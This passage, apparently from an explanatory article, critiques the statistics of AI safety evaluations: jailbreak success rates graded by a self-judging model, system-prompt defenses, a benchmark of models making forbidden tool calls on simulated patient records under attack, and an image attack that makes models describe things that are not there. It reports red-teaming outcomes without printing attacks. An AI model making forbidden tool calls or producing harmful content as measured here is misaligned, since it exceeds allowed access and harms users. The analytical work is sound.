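The main judge, Phi-4, is also one of the seven models under test, so it grades its own responses. It receives only the first 500 characters of each response, and the researchers haven't yet validated it against human labels. They chose the rule for success after seeing the judge's results. Under this rule, a response counts if it gives usable harmful content, or some harmful content with heavy caveats or missing details. If only usable content counts, the ASRs fall to between 0.4% and 8.8%, and five pairs of models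 differ significantly after Holm's correction. All five include Mistral, but its difference from Phi-4 (22 successes against 7) is no longer significant after the correction.

The study also tested four defenses on two of the models, with 20 prompts each. The best one, a system prompt that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests, reduced successes from 10 to 2 on Mistral and from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1. Taken separately, both reductions are significant however many prompts succeeded both with and without the defense, with exact p-values of 0.008 to 0.04 for Mistral and 0.008 to 0.02 for Llama-3.1. But with eight such comparisons, Holm's first threshold is 0.00625, so neither reduction is significant in the exact test after correction. The program with the apostrophe problem also judged these responses, and the study calls the results provisional.

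One paper concludes that a model's size doesn't predict its robustness, based on a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models (p = 0.12). With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The data are therefore compatible with both no relationship and a strong one.

### Eighteen contrasts between prompts

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, corrected for multiple tests. They gave six models access to simulated tools, such as a database of patient records, and measured how often each model avoided making any forbidden tool call. Fixed rules determined whether a call was forbidden, so no judge added noise. Each model faced 42 attack scenarios under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use.

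Comparing the prompts in pairs gives three contrasts for each model, or 18 in all. All 18 were significant at the 5% level, and 16 survived a Bonferroni correction. The two exceptions were the contrasts between the neutral and tool-encouraging prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Some of the effects were very large. GPT-5.2, for example, avoided forbidden calls 73% of the time with the safety prompt and 16% with the tool-encouraging one. These tests compare prompts on the same model, so differences between models might not survive as often.

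Each rate is based on about 756 outcomes, but these come from only 42 scenarios. Each scenario appeared in two wordings and at three levels of monitoring, with three runs of each combination. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their z-tests don't account for the similarity between runs, which makes the p-values too small. They therefore kept one randomly chosen run per configuration and repeated the tests with 100 random seeds. Of the 16 surviving contrasts, 13 remained significant, including all six between the neutral and safety prompts.

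It isn't clear which threshold those 13 met. Cartagena and Teixeira put the reduced sample at about 84 outcomes per rate. At that size, DeepSeek V3.2's rates of 21% and 38% give a p-value of 0.016, well above the corrected threshold of 0.0028. Either the check used the uncorrected 5% threshold or the sample was larger than stated.

Keeping one run still counts the two wordings of a scenario separately, though they may well produce similar outcomes. A much stricter check treats all 18 outcomes for a scenario as one observation, which leaves 42 observations per rate. In an unpaired test on the published rates, about seven of the 18 contrasts would then remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, all of them involving the safety prompt. A proper analysis by scenario would presumably find between seven and 16 significant contrasts.

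The study's differences between models show that a statistically significant result can still be easy to misread. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls 80% of the time, and the other five models did so between 21% and 33% of the time. That gap would be significant even with 42 observations per model. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of these interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among interactions with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The 80% figure correctly describes what Claude did, but it is weak evidence that Claude is better at telling forbidden calls from permitted ones. Comparing only interactions with tool calls is also imperfect, because it leaves each model with a different selection of scenarios.

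### Narrow leads and wide ones

Tables often bold leads that the data can't support. In the main table from Ma and colleagues, one version of their defense kept a Llama model safe in 510 of 516 AdvBench conversations (98.8%), and the strongest rival defense did so in 505 (97.9%). The exact p-value is between 0.06 and 0.33, depending on how many failures the two defenses share, so the lead isn't significant even before allowing for the several conversations built from each request. On attacks written by people, the other version of their defense led the same rival by 19 points, which is much stronger evidence that the method works. The main table has no intervals, but an appendix repeats it with them.

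Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) describe their narrow leads more carefully in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* They altered images to make models describe something that wasn't there, so a success is a wrong description rather than a harmful response. Their attack had the highest success rate on all three commercial models, but on two of them it beat the best rival by only one image out of 100. They report Wilson intervals and advise caution about these two leads. On the third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, their attack succeeded 70 times and the best rival 20 times, a difference that is significant however many images both attacks succeeded on.

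In their results, the attack succeeded on 97 of 100 images with GPT-5, 85 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70 with Claude. All three differences between models are statistically significant in an unpaired test with Holm's correction. If the models were tested on the same 100 images, the differences are also significant in McNemar's exact test, however much the successes overlap.

But the ranking of GPT-5 and Gemini depends on the definition of success. An automated score from 0 to 1 measured how closely each description matched the intended false one, and a score of 0.3 counted as a success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report the results for stricter cutoffs:

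| Cutoff | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini has an unpaired p-value of 0.14, and at 0.8 the gap disappears. Claude's lower rate is significant at every cutoff, regardless of how much the models' results overlap. Repeating the whole procedure at several cutoffs is therefore worthwhile when a judge gives graded scores.

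### What papers report

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and is the closest thing to a survey of reporting practice. Of these benchmarks, 79% use the share of binary outcomes, such as attack success or failure, as their main or only measure, typically without confidence intervals. Although 94% acknowledge some uncertainty, they mostly do so in disclaimers. Efforts to reduce the uncertainty concentrate on the judges, for example by having several of them vote. Few benchmarks repeat their runs or vary their prompts.

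Yu and colleagues coded their counts by hand and describe them as indicative. They don't report in their main results how many benchmarks give intervals or significance tests, and a review of benchmarks doesn't cover all the papers that use them to compare models. Beyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evaluations rarely report uncertainty. One of the few exceptions they cite is the OpenAI paper whose claim they re-tested.

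Reporting of uncertainty varies in 2026. *Breaking the Assumptions* gives Wilson intervals and reports differences in percentage points alongside its tests. *PACE* specifies McNemar's exact test with Holm's correction for any claim of significance, but makes no such claim, and its main tables have no intervals. It does not pool attack success across benchmarks, because they define success differently. Anthropic gave a margin for each of the harmless-response rates quoted earlier from its system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

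No one appears to have estimated how many published differences in ASR would survive these checks. The cases here can't be used for an estimate because they come from a handful of papers whose tables happened to contain enough detail for recalculation. An estimate would need a random sample of papers, preferably with the outcome of every request.
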